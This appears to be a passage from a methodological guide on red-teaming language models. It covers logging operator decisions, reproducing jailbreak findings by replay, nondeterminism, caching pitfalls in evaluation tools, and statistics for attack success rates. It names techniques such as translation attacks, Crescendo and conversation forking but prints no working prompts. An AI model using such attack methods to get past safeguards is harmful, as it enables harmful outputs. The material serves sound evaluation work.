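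The researchers had to work out afterwards who had used automation. They grouped a user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They counted sessions with over 1,000 requests, or with more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and those with 10 or fewer as manual. A statistical classifier and two language models helped with the rest. Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o flagged 881. The final total was 868, although the stated rule of accepting a session if either model flagged it should have given at least 881.

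The headline result is that automated approaches solved 69.5% of the challenges people tried them on, against 47.6% for manual ones. The "automated" group includes everyone who used any automation on a challenge, even if they also worked by hand:

| Approach to one challenge by one user | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Only automated sessions | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual sessions | 187 | 63.1% |
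| Only manual sessions | About 6,280 | 47.6% |

More than half of the "automated" cases were therefore mixed. Moving them to the manual group would leave 76.9% for automation and about 48% for everything else, widening the gap from 22 points to 29 without any change in the attacks.

People may have turned to a second approach because the first had failed, which would leave the mixed group with harder challenges. The difference between 76.9% and 63.1% therefore also doesn't show that human involvement lowered success. Mulla and colleagues point out a similar bias in the main comparison, since few people write a program for something they can solve by hand in five minutes.

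Automated sessions also averaged more attempts than manual ones (472.5 versus 8.0). Some of the 22-point gap probably reflects persistence, because the manual group includes people who tried a few messages and left, and the automated group consists largely of people who cared enough to write code. The sorting rules can also mislabel sessions. A script that succeeded on its third request would count as manual, as would a person pasting in a chatbot's drafts at a normal typing pace.

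The comparison between "human" and "automated" isn't valid once people use tools. The Crucible data shows only that users who automated some of their work solved more challenges, partly because of what kind of users they were and how many attempts they made. More recent tools such as PersonaTeaming, where people and a program write the prompts together, make these categories even harder to apply.

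A team can still compare working methods if it defines them in advance. It could assign the same objectives at random to an attacker running alone, an operator typing every message, and an operator who can edit the attacker's drafts, with equal limits on time and requests. Authorship records would then show whether people followed the method and how much the operators in the third group edited the drafts.

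### What operators should write down

Detailed records take time, and most operators would rather spend it on attacks. Software should therefore automatically save whatever it can: accounts, times, drafts, final texts, converter settings and changed verdicts. Somebody still has to write down the reasons for decisions.

In comments on their work, one of Scale AI's red teamers suspected that a target had retained messages that forking had removed from the conversation. The red teamer sometimes added harmless questions, on subjects such as sheep in New Zealand, to separate the new attempt from the old one, without knowing whether it helped. A complete log would include these questions, but without the comment, a reader might take them for a mistake or a new technique.

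The same dataset allows a rough estimate of how long writing notes would take. Scale AI asked for one message with each successful attack, explaining the red teamer's choices and the other ideas they had tried. If each note took 30 seconds, 537 notes would take about four and a half hours. Notes on all 2,912 prompts would take about 24 hours, and many would probably add little beyond "trying again". This requirement may also lead people to enter whatever the software accepts.

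A reasonable compromise is to ask operators for a one-sentence note when they fork a conversation, abandon a promising branch, substantially rewrite a model's draft or overrule a judge. Ben would have written one note for B. Failed attempts need notes too, because an operator who gives up often knows something the next person will otherwise have to rediscover.

Operators should write these notes before they know the result, because success makes a plan look better than it was. Even then, a note is evidence only of what the operator believed. Ben thought the attacker had asked for too much at turn 5, and M1 partly complied with his gentler message, but it might have done the same if he had sent the attacker's fifth message again.

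## Reproducing a failure from its record

Resending a message is the easiest way to check a finding, but people who say they "reproduced" a failure may have run any of four tests.

### Four tests with one name

Carla's 20 repetitions resampled the last reply and kept everything before it unchanged. The test measures how often M2 fails from exactly that point, but not how hard it is to reach that point.

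A full replay starts from turn 1. The operator sends the recorded messages one at a time, and the target writes a new reply to each. If this worked for conversation C, it would show that someone who pastes six messages into a chat window can get the harmful answer without inserting any replies. But the recorded messages are fixed, so the replay may fail where a live attacker would have changed the next message in response to the target's new reply.

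Rerunning the procedure means giving a fresh attacker the same objective, instructions and limits, and letting it write new messages. A success shows that the method still works, but the attacker may have taken a different route, so the result is little evidence about the original transcript.

The fourth test sends the transcript to another target, as Carla did when she loaded B for M2. It shows whether the other target has the same weakness, but it can't confirm the original finding, because M2's answer isn't evidence of what M1 would do a second time.

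Resampling replies and replaying the full conversation can give very different results without contradicting each other. If M2 complies in 14 of 20 resampled replies but in only one of 20 full replays, it is weak mainly against people who can supply the conversation history. A report that says only that the failure was "reproduced" would leave this out.

### What has to stay the same

Each test holds different parts of the record fixed:

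| Part of the record | Resample the last reply | Full replay | Rerun the procedure | Another target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's version | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| System prompt, sampling settings, tools | Same | Same | Same | Same where the new target accepts them |
| Operator's messages | Saved text | Saved text | New | Saved text |
| Target's earlier replies | Saved text | New | New | Saved text |
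| Converters | Off | Off | On, same version and settings | Off |
| Attacker's version and instructions | Not used | Not used | Same | Not used |
| Judge's version and instructions | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Converters stay off when the test uses saved text, because that text has already been through them. If Carla left her translation converter on, it could translate the message twice. If she started again from her English original, a model doing the translation might choose different words. To reproduce an agent's failure, the team also has to restore the agent's environment.

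Inspect's logs already hold much of this information. According to UK AISI, they record the model, its address, the generation settings, the package versions and the code's Git commit, with a flag for uncommitted changes. If the flag is set, the commit alone won't restore the code that ran. The logs also list any "model fallbacks", where a substitute model replaced the requested one. By default, though, Inspect keeps the raw requests for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that caused errors. A red team that wants exact replays should set it to keep them all.

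Whether a failure can be reproduced depends on the judge as well as the target. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language such as Zulu. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and in 2.7% when a judge model assessed the content. For one target, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for scoring only translated the request back into English. If a team changed judges between the discovery and the replay, a finding like Carla's could disappear even if M2 stayed the same.

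The same judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave ten harmful verdicts in a row. Crescendo succeeded 86% of the time with the judge's randomness switched off, but only 32% with it turned up. The drop came from the judge, so scoring a saved reply again tests the judge's consistency and not whether the target would fail again.

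### When two runs count as the same

It is easy to make mistakes when comparing all these settings by eye, so PyRIT summarises them in hashes. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.identifiers*, PyRIT describes each target, converter, judge or attack by its class, settings and the components inside it, then computes a SHA-256 hash of the description. This hash is often too strict. If Carla reaches M2 through a different endpoint (web address), the hash changes although M2 probably behaves the same.

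PyRIT therefore computes a separate evaluation hash that leaves out operational details such as the endpoint and the limit on requests per minute. For a target, the hash includes the underlying model's name, the temperature and top_p, which limits how unlikely the model's word choices can be.

For a judge, the evaluation hash also reflects its instructions. In *Scoring Scorers*, Song (2026) explains that the judge's class is not enough to identify it, because its system prompt, scoring rubric, model and temperature can all affect its verdicts. PyRIT uses the hash to look up how well that setup agreed with human graders, if anyone has measured it. Including the hash in a replay report lets readers look up that measurement too.

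The evaluation hash for a whole attack is easier to misread. It ignores the judge, the objective and everything about the target's settings except the temperature:

| Difference between two runs | Attack's configuration hash | Target's evaluation hash | Attack's evaluation hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 at another endpoint | Different | Same | Same |
| M1 instead of M2, otherwise set up alike | Different | Different | Same |
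| M2 at another temperature | Different | Different | Different |
| Another judge | Different | Same | Same |
| Provider updates M2 but keeps its name | Same | Same | Same |

If two attacks have the same evaluation hash, they used the same technique, which is helpful for comparing models. The matching hash doesn't make a run on one model a replay of a run on another.

Two runs should count as repeats of one test when the exact input, the system prompt and tools, the target's evaluation hash and the judge's evaluation hash all match, and the provider hasn't changed the model in between. A different endpoint is usually acceptable, but the team should also keep the configuration hash in case one deployment has an extra content filter. It should save PyRIT's version too, because the hashes cover a component's class name but not its code, and Microsoft's developers can change which settings the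 evaluation hash includes.

### Why replies vary at temperature zero

The target may answer differently even if everything in the record matches. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. Above temperature zero, the software picks a token at random, favouring high scores, and a fixed seed makes it repeat the same picks. At temperature zero, it always takes the top-scoring token, so the reply should be identical every time.

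Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained in 2025 where the order of additions changes, and *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. A server groups requests from many users into a batch, and the chips add numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size, which can change the rounding. A batch of the same size and shape normally gives the same result each time, but Carla can't control how many other people send requests at the same moment. Removing the rounding differences takes changes to the server, because a seed controls only the random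 picks (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

The differences are tiny, but they add up over a long reply. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two tokens were almost tied. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing, so the batch size caused the changes. Yet when a small model answered school maths problems, 53.8% of its answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger model, where two replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens but diverged quickly after the first difference.

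A quick test for this problem can mislead. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batch size had no effect on one model when the input was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, batches of 32 had no effect, but batches of 8 or 16 did. Carla could test a prompt of one length, get identical replies, and wrongly conclude that her conversation would replay exactly.

Commercial models can also give different outputs when the same prompt is repeated. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models, ten times each, at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

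A team that runs its own target can process one request at a time or use software that always adds numbers in the same order, but both slow the server down. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests slowed from 931 tokens per second to about 415 because one request needed a repeatable answer. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size groups and redoes any part that doesn't match, which mainly slows the requests that need repeatable answers.

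Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to have fewer near-ties, which cut the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. Retraining doesn't help with a replay, because the retrained model is a different target.

Teams that test through a provider's API have none of these options. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of October 21, 2026 rejects the temperature setting, so teams can't rerun an old record that specifies temperature zero on that version without changing it.

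Repeatable answers aren't always desirable. A red team usually wants to know how often users could get a harmful reply, so it should replay at the settings users have and, in most cases, report the result as a rate. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that rounding shifts the probabilities from which the software picks, so rounding may still matter at those settings.

### When the provider changes or retires the model

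Sometimes the original target is no longer available. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and requests for it now fail. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on January 22, 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, which is enough time for a last set of replays if someone notices the announcement promptly. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons, and it has promised to preserve the models' weights, the numbers learned in training. OpenAI also stops accepting requests for models it has shut down, at least through its standard API.

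Some cloud platforms set their own dates, so a retired model may survive elsewhere for a while. Amazon Bedrock does this for Claude models.

A redirect to another model is harder to notice than an error. Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* states that, from November 19, 2026, the company's platform automatically sends calls for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A script that replays an old Gemini 3.6 Flash failure there will then run on the wrong model without an error. If the newer model refuses, the team may conclude that the original finding was a fluke. The team should save the model name returned with each reply and check the provider's notices, since the returned name might not show the switch.

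Once the original target is gone, the team can test only on another target. It should mark the old finding "target unavailable" and record any success on the replacement as a new finding.

### Working out a replay rate

M2 complied the first time Carla sent her sixth message, and then in 14 of 20 replays. The compliance rate is 14 of 20, which excludes the first run because Carla replayed the message after seeing it work. If M2 had refused, she would probably have tried something else, so the run that led to the replays was bound to be a success.

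Including the discovery run changes the success rate only slightly here, from 70% to 71%, but the difference grows with fewer replays. One success in five replays is 20%, and adding the discovery run makes it two in six, or 33%.

The discovery run still shows that the failure can happen, which is important when the failure is rare. Suppose an automated attacker tries 100 different messages once each, and each has a 2% chance of working. About two will succeed, and each of those will have a recorded success rate of 100%. If the team then replays one of them 20 times, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that it will never succeed, even though the failure is real.

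Twenty replays also leave a lot of uncertainty about a common failure. The Wilson interval, which Monteuuis and colleagues also use, gives a range of plausible rates:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of replays, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 of 20, this comes to (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48% to 85%. The formula printed in Monteuuis and colleagues' appendix divides the margin by 1 + z²/n twice, which would give too narrow a range, 51% to 82%. If one of the 14 verdicts was wrong, the count is 13 of 20 and the interval is 43% to 82%.

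The interval is valid only if each replay is an independent try with the same chance of success. It also applies only to this message sent after this history, so Carla shouldn't pool the replays with other attempts to estimate her attack's general success rate.

Suppose the company releases a new version of M2, which refuses all 20 times. If its true compliance rate is p, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 14%. The new version is almost certainly more resistant than the old one, whose interval had a lower bound of 48%. But a rate of 14% would still be a serious weakness, because an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. Carla would need 59 refusals in a row to bring the upper bound down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

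A single refusal is even weaker evidence. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, none succeeded under any of their three judges. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times, and a judge model found at least one success for half of them. The true share could be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent or off topic and the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake. But the first round of refusals clearly didn't show that the model would refuse those requests every time.

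### When a cache imitates a replay

All these calculations fail if the replies aren't new. A response cache stores replies and returns the stored one when the same request comes in again, which saves money while people develop a test.

Inspect's cache is off by default. When it is on, it reuses a reply if the model's name and address, the messages, the settings, the tools and the epoch number all match, as UK AISI's *Caching* describes. Because the epoch number must match, 20 epochs normally produce 20 separate replies. An operator can exclude the epoch number from the comparison, and then all 20 epochs can receive the same reply. If they do, and M2's true success rate is 70%, Carla would have a 70% chance of seeing 20 successes out of 20 and a 30% chance of seeing none.

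Even with the separation on, a second round can reuse replies from the first. Inspect keeps replies for a week by default, so if Carla repeated the whole test on Thursday, she could get Monday's 20 replies back. She would again count 14 of 20, and could mistake the exact match for strong confirmation.

The cache can also return a reply from an older version of the model. A name such as "gpt-5.5" may point to different versions over time, but the cache identifies the model only by name. A team that checks whether an update fixed a failure could therefore get the old version's harmful reply and report that the update didn't help. UK AISI recommends using model names that include the version's date.

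Caching is another problem for automated attackers that roll back conversations. If an attacker returns to the same point three times and sends the same next message each time, the three requests are identical, so an ordinary cache would answer the second and third with the first reply. The three branches would then appear to confirm one another, although the target had answered only once.

Petri avoids this by adding each branch's position to the information the cache compares. According to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri.target*, the original conversation has an empty path, the first branch from it is "0", and the second branch from that branch is "0.1". The three branches in the example would have the paths "0", "1" and "2", so each would get its own reply. Meridian Labs added this protection in version 3.0.6. Someone who writes their own target program for Petri has to call the function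 `scoped_cache` to get it.

The paths distinguish branches within one audit, but a second audit that branches in the same way produces the same paths. If the cache still holds the target's old replies, it returns them, so the second audit isn't independent of the first. According to Meridian Labs, the cache option also covers the auditor and the judge, so the auditor might repeat its old messages word for word. The option is off by default, and leaving it off avoids this reuse when rerunning an attack to test it again.

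Petri also reuses recorded steps on purpose. When it creates a branch, it replays the record up to the branch point and calls the model only after that. If the program's calls come in a different order from the recorded ones, Petri stops with a `ReplayDesyncError`. A replay that finishes without this error may still contain no new model output.

Providers' own prompt caches are mostly harmless here. They save the work of processing the input, and the model still writes a new reply.

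### A replay procedure

1. Choose the test that fits the question, and fix the number of runs in advance. Stopping as soon as the rate looks good would bias it.
2. Check that the original target is still available and that the provider isn't redirecting requests. Compare the system prompt, tools, sampling settings and hashes with the record.
3. Turn off response caches. For a test that uses saved text, turn off converters too, and compare the outgoing request with the original.
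4. Send one harmless message to check that the connection, tools and judge work.
5. Complete all the planned runs. Save every reply with its time and the model name returned, and list connection errors separately from refusals.
6. Use the original judge, and have a person read a sample of both successes and failures.
7. Report the number of successes, the number of runs and the interval. Mention the discovery run separately.

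If the replay fails, the team should report what it tested and what differed from the original. For the new version of M2, the report might look like this:

```
finding:         C, turn 6
test:            last reply resampled
discovery run:   success, not counted
earlier result:  old version of M2, 14 of 20 (48% to 85%)
new result:      new version of M2, 0 of 20 (upper bound 14%)
input:           identical to the original
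judge:           same version and instructions
cache:           off
differences:     target's version
status:          rate has fallen, not shown to be zero
```

Marking the finding "not reproduced" would be accurate but incomplete, and marking it "fixed" would overstate the result. The company may have trained the new version on this transcript, in which case it might refuse these words and still comply with slightly different ones. The team should rerun the procedure with a fresh attacker before closing the finding.

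If nothing about the target has changed and the replay still doesn't reproduce the failure, the team should first look for a difference in the input, the tools or the judge. It should then reread the original reply to make sure that it was a failure. If it was, and the team finds no difference, it should keep the finding open as a rare failure and attach the original reply and the number of unsuccessful replays.

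## Counting successes among related conversations

Carla's 14 successes in 20 replays measure how often M2 complies with one particular message after one particular history. A manager is more likely to ask how often attacks on M2 succeed in general. Suppose the team also ran 40 unrelated conversations with M2, each starting from an empty history, and the attack succeeded in four of them. Combining all the attempts gives 18 successes in 60, or 30%.

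That figure depends on how many replays Carla ran. If she had run 200 with the same 70% success rate, the total would be 144 of 240, or 60%, although M2 would be no weaker. Without any replays, the figure would be 10%.

The team can instead give every family equal weight. Each unrelated conversation is its own family, and the replays together form a 41st family with an average of 0.7. The result is (4 + 0.7) / 41, or about 11%, and it would be the same after 200 replays.

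| Method of counting | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt counts equally | 18 of 60, or 30% | What share of the attempts in this log succeeded? |
| Every family counts equally | 4.7 of 41, or 11% | If someone picks a family at random and then one attempt from it, how likely is a success? |
| A family counts if anything in it worked | 5 of 41, or 12% | In how many families did at least one attempt succeed? |

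The 30% is useful for estimating how many harmful replies reviewers will have to read. The 11% is closer to what most people mean by a success rate, but it still mixes two kinds of evidence. Carla replayed her message because she had seen it work, while nobody chose the other 40 conversations for their results. The safest approach is to report the 4 successes in 40 from a fresh start separately from the 14 in 20 from Carla's history.

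All these counts assume that the team has already removed copied replies. Conversations A and B are also in Carla's family, but they tested M1, so they don't belong in a rate for M2. If a conversation includes turns from two families, the team should treat both as one family from then on.

Inspect can do the averaging if each sample has a family label. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, the `grouped()` function calculates a result for each group and an overall figure. By default, the overall figure counts every sample equally, which gives 30% here. With the setting `all="groups"`, the overall figure is the average of the group results, which is 11%. Each unrelated conversation needs its own label for this to work. If all 40 have the label "none", Inspect treats them as one family with a 10% success rate, averages that with Carla's 70%, and reports 40%.

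### How much information 20 replays carry

Attempts in the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 replays provide less information about attacks in general than 20 unrelated attempts would. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect.

Let m be the number of attempts in a family, σ² the variance of each outcome, and ρ the correlation between any two outcomes in the family. If ρ is 0, one outcome gives no information about another. If it is 1, they always match. The sum of the m outcomes has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the family's average:

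```
variance of average = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m²
                    = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]
```

For m independent attempts, the variance of the mean would be σ²/m. A correlation of ρ between attempts multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect. With 20 replays and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, so the replays give as much information as 20 / 12.4, or about 1.6, independent attempts. Another 180 replays would raise this only to about 1.7, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ however many are added.

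The interval for Carla's replayed message is unaffected. The correlation matters only when the team uses the family as evidence about other attacks.

For the same reason, nobody can estimate ρ from Carla's family alone. She could get 14 of 20 if every attack works 70% of the time, in which case ρ is 0, or if a few attacks usually work and the rest never do, in which case ρ is large.

Suppose the team replays five different openings 20 times each and gets 18, 14, 2, 1 and 0 successes. The five success rates have a variance of 0.175. Chance within the families accounts for about 0.005 of this, which leaves 0.170 for real differences between families. Outcomes within a family have an average variance of about 0.092. The estimate of ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between families, 0.170 / (0.170 + 0.092), or about 0.65. Five families are too few to estimate ρ precisely,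 but enough to show that the correlation is substantial.

### Clustered standard errors

The design effect formula assumes families of equal size, while the team has one family of 20 and 40 families of one. Clustered standard errors work with unequal sizes and don't require a separate estimate of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, took the method from the social sciences and applied it to tests of language models. In his formula, n is the number of attempts, s is an outcome (1 or 0), s̄ is the average outcome, and SE is the ordinary standard error:

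```
clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )
```

The sum covers every pair of different attempts in the same family and counts each pair in both orders. If outcomes in a family tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

For the 60 attempts, the ordinary standard error is 6.0 percentage points and the clustered standard error is 13.9. Using the clustered one widens the 95% interval around the 30% from 18% to 42% out to 3% to 57%. It doesn't change the 30%, so a team that wants the average across families has to calculate that separately. That average is 11%, with a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval of roughly 2% to 21%.

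Miller also found large differences in real tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages. A red team that sends one request through ten translation converters has data much like MGSM's and should put all ten versions in one family. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions, which here would be "60 attempts in 41 families".

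In Inspect, `stderr(cluster="family")` computes the clustered standard error. For outcomes that are either success or failure, UK AISI recommends `ci_wilson()`, which accepts the same cluster setting.

The family label should identify the conversation at the root of the family. If it identifies the immediate parent instead, two forks of different copies of A will look unrelated. Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few families or when one family contains a large share of the attempts, as Carla's does with a third. *Clustered and Robust Inference*, a textbook chapter, covers clustering at the wrong level and corrections for small numbers of clusters.

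Miller's analysis also helps decide how many replays to run. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across openings, trying each opening twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average success rate by a third. Four tries cut it by half, and no number of tries can cut it by more than two-thirds. To estimate a general success rate, new openings are usually a better use of the budget than more replays.

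### Success from a prefix and from a fresh start

Carla's 70% success rate is conditional on the conversation having reached turn 5 with a partial answer. To estimate the rate for someone starting a new conversation, the team also needs to know how often an attack reaches that point.

Suppose the team runs Ana's attacker against M2 from the first turn 50 times, and M2 gives a comparable partial answer in three runs. That is 6%, so the overall rate is about 0.06 × 0.70, or 4.2%. The team should define "comparable" before the runs, because it could easily stretch the definition afterwards.

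The 4.2% figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that M2 is as likely to comply after its own partial answer as after M1's, which the team can check by continuing from the three new prefixes. The second is that attacks succeed only after a partial answer at turn 5. If some succeed without one, the team has to add them.

The estimate is also imprecise. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 50 is about 2% to 16%, so even if the 70% were exact, the overall rate could be from 1.4% to 11%.

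### Turning forks into a valid estimate

Engineers who simulate rare accidents have a method that deliberately forks simulation runs. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin trace it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2016) describes the basic version, which divides the route to the rare event into milestones. Whenever a run reaches a milestone, the program copies it a fixed number of times, and each copy continues independently.

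For M2, the milestone could be a partial answer by turn 5:

1. Start 50 fresh conversations.
2. Fork each one that reaches the milestone 20 times. If three do, there are 60 forks.
3. Run every fork to the end. Suppose 42 succeed.
4. Divide by the number of forks there would have been if all 50 had reached the milestone, which is 50 × 20 = 1,000.

The estimate is 42 / 1,000, or 4.2%. It counts each of the 47 unsuccessful runs as 20 failed forks, although those forks never took place. Counting only the conversations in the database would give 42 successes out of 107 (47 failed runs and 60 forks), or 39%.

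The expected number of successes is 50 × (chance of reaching the milestone) × 20 × (chance of success from there). Dividing by 1,000, which is 50 × 20, leaves the product of the two chances, which is the overall rate. With more milestones, the team also divides by the number of forks at each one. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

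The number of forks can vary between runs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) give each partial reply a weight and, at intervals, copy the promising ones and drop some of the others. They assign the weights so that each group of similar partial replies keeps its total weight. Their estimate is the total weight of the successes, and they prove that it is unbiased whatever the grouping or number of copies. In the example, each fresh run starts with a weight of 1/50, so twenty forks of one run would weigh 1/1,000 each, and five forks of another would weigh 1/250 each.

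Liu and colleagues split single replies as the model writes them, but the same arithmetic works between turns if the red team follows certain rules:

- The number of forks can depend on the conversation so far, but not on how its own forks turn out. If Ben keeps forking a prefix until one fork succeeds, and each fork really has a 10% chance, dividing one success by the number of forks gives about 26% on average.
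- Each fork has to continue as the original attack would have. If the attacker remembers abandoned branches, as Petri's auditor does, the team has to restore its memory as well as the target's.
- Every prefix has to come from a fresh run against the target, so Carla's replays don't qualify.
- The record has to include every fresh run, every fork, and the rule for choosing what to fork. Without the 47 failures, the estimate is impossible to calculate.

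Lagnoux and Lezaud's variance formula gives the 4.2% estimate a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points if all prefixes at the milestone are equally promising. In that case, about 98% of the variance comes from having only 50 fresh runs, so forking each prefix 40 times would hardly reduce the standard error.

An earlier milestone would reduce the standard error. Lagnoux and Lezaud advise choosing milestones so that each step has about the same chance of success, and setting the number of forks per run to about one divided by that chance. Here that means a milestone that about 20% of runs reach, with five forks from each of those runs. The total number of forks would fall slightly, to about 51, and the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points.

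Finding good milestones is harder for conversations than for many physical systems. Liu and colleagues judge which partial replies are promising from the model's internal activity, which a team testing through an API can't see. Such a team could use a judge's score for partial compliance instead. A poor milestone wastes forks but doesn't bias the weighted estimate. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning the milestones from data. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) choose their levels during the run. However, they sample from a fitted approximation of a small model's internal states, and errors in that approximation can bias the result.

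### Branches missing from the denominator

Splitting also lets a team abandon conversations without distorting the count. L'Ecuyer and colleagues explain that a simulation can end unpromising runs at random if the surviving runs are weighted to make up for them. Suppose 40 conversations look unpromising after turn 3. The team picks ten at random to continue and gives each a weight of four. If one succeeds, it counts as four successes among the 40.

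Operators usually abandon branches by judgement, so the correction isn't available. Suppose they finish 30 of 50 branches, six of which succeed, and abandon the other 20. Leaving out the abandoned branches gives a success rate of 20%. Counting them as failures gives 12%, and counting them as successes gives 52%. The true rate is probably near the low end if the operators judged well, but the record can't show this. The team should report the 12% as a lower bound and, if the answer matters, finish a random sample of the abandoned branches.

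Deleting branches causes a larger error. Suppose an automated attacker tries eight endings for each of 25 harmful requests, and for ten of the requests, exactly one ending works. The attack succeeds on 10 of 25 requests (40%) and 10 of 200 endings (5%). If the tool keeps only the best conversation for each request, the log contains 25 conversations, ten of them successful. A reader will probably mistake 40% for the chance that a single conversation succeeds.

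### Counting the best of several attempts

The 40% in that example is a best-of-8 rate, the share of requests for which at least one of eight attempts succeeded. This is a reasonable measure, since real attackers can also try again. But it rises with the number of attempts, even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Carla's message, with a 70% chance of success per attempt, would succeed at least once in three attempts 97% of the time.

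Putting an average rate for many requests into this formula is a mistake, because the result depends on how the rate varies between requests. With an average of 10%, the best-of-10 rate is 65% if every request has a 10% chance, but only 10% if one request in ten always works and the others never do. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for these differences by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. From 100 samples, they predicted success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

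Inspect's `pass_at_k` option calculates the best-of-k rate from repeated epochs, and `pass_k_k` gives the chance that all k attempts succeed. Both need epochs that don't share cached replies.

Many attacks stop at the first success, which distorts the success rate per attempt. Suppose one request works half the time, another never works, and the limit is ten attempts per request. The attacker makes about two attempts at the first request on average, and ten at the second. Dividing one success by 12 attempts gives 8%, although the two requests' chances of success per attempt average 25%. The first figure is lower because harder requests take up more of the attempts.

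*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test, such as 1, 5, 10 and 50, and reporting results for all of them. A team that picks one number afterwards can choose the one with the most flattering result.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that published comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and the measured rates are sound estimates of them (measurement validity).

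Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for a rival. Their attack sampled 392 replies for each request, using 49 combinations of settings, and a scoring program picked the best, while the rival got only one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

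When they repeated part of the experiment, the success rate for single replies stayed near 20% under most settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with the randomness of the model's replies. In another test, they sent ordinary harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at high randomness, with no attack, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The judges differed, so these two figures aren't strictly comparable either, but any attack that reports a best-of-50 rate should have to beat the no-attack baseline.

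A measurement can be invalid because of the requests it uses. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about politics clearly asked for something that broke the provider's rules.

It can also fail because of the judge:

```
expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)
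```

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens when the TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first model and 90% and 30% for the second. A team that has measured the TPR and FPR can recover the true rate as (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 50% for both models.

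Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since one real example is enough to show that a failure is possible. An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), went further and said that success rates generally shouldn't be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version is more useful to a team deciding which of two models to release, because it states conditions for comparing success rates.

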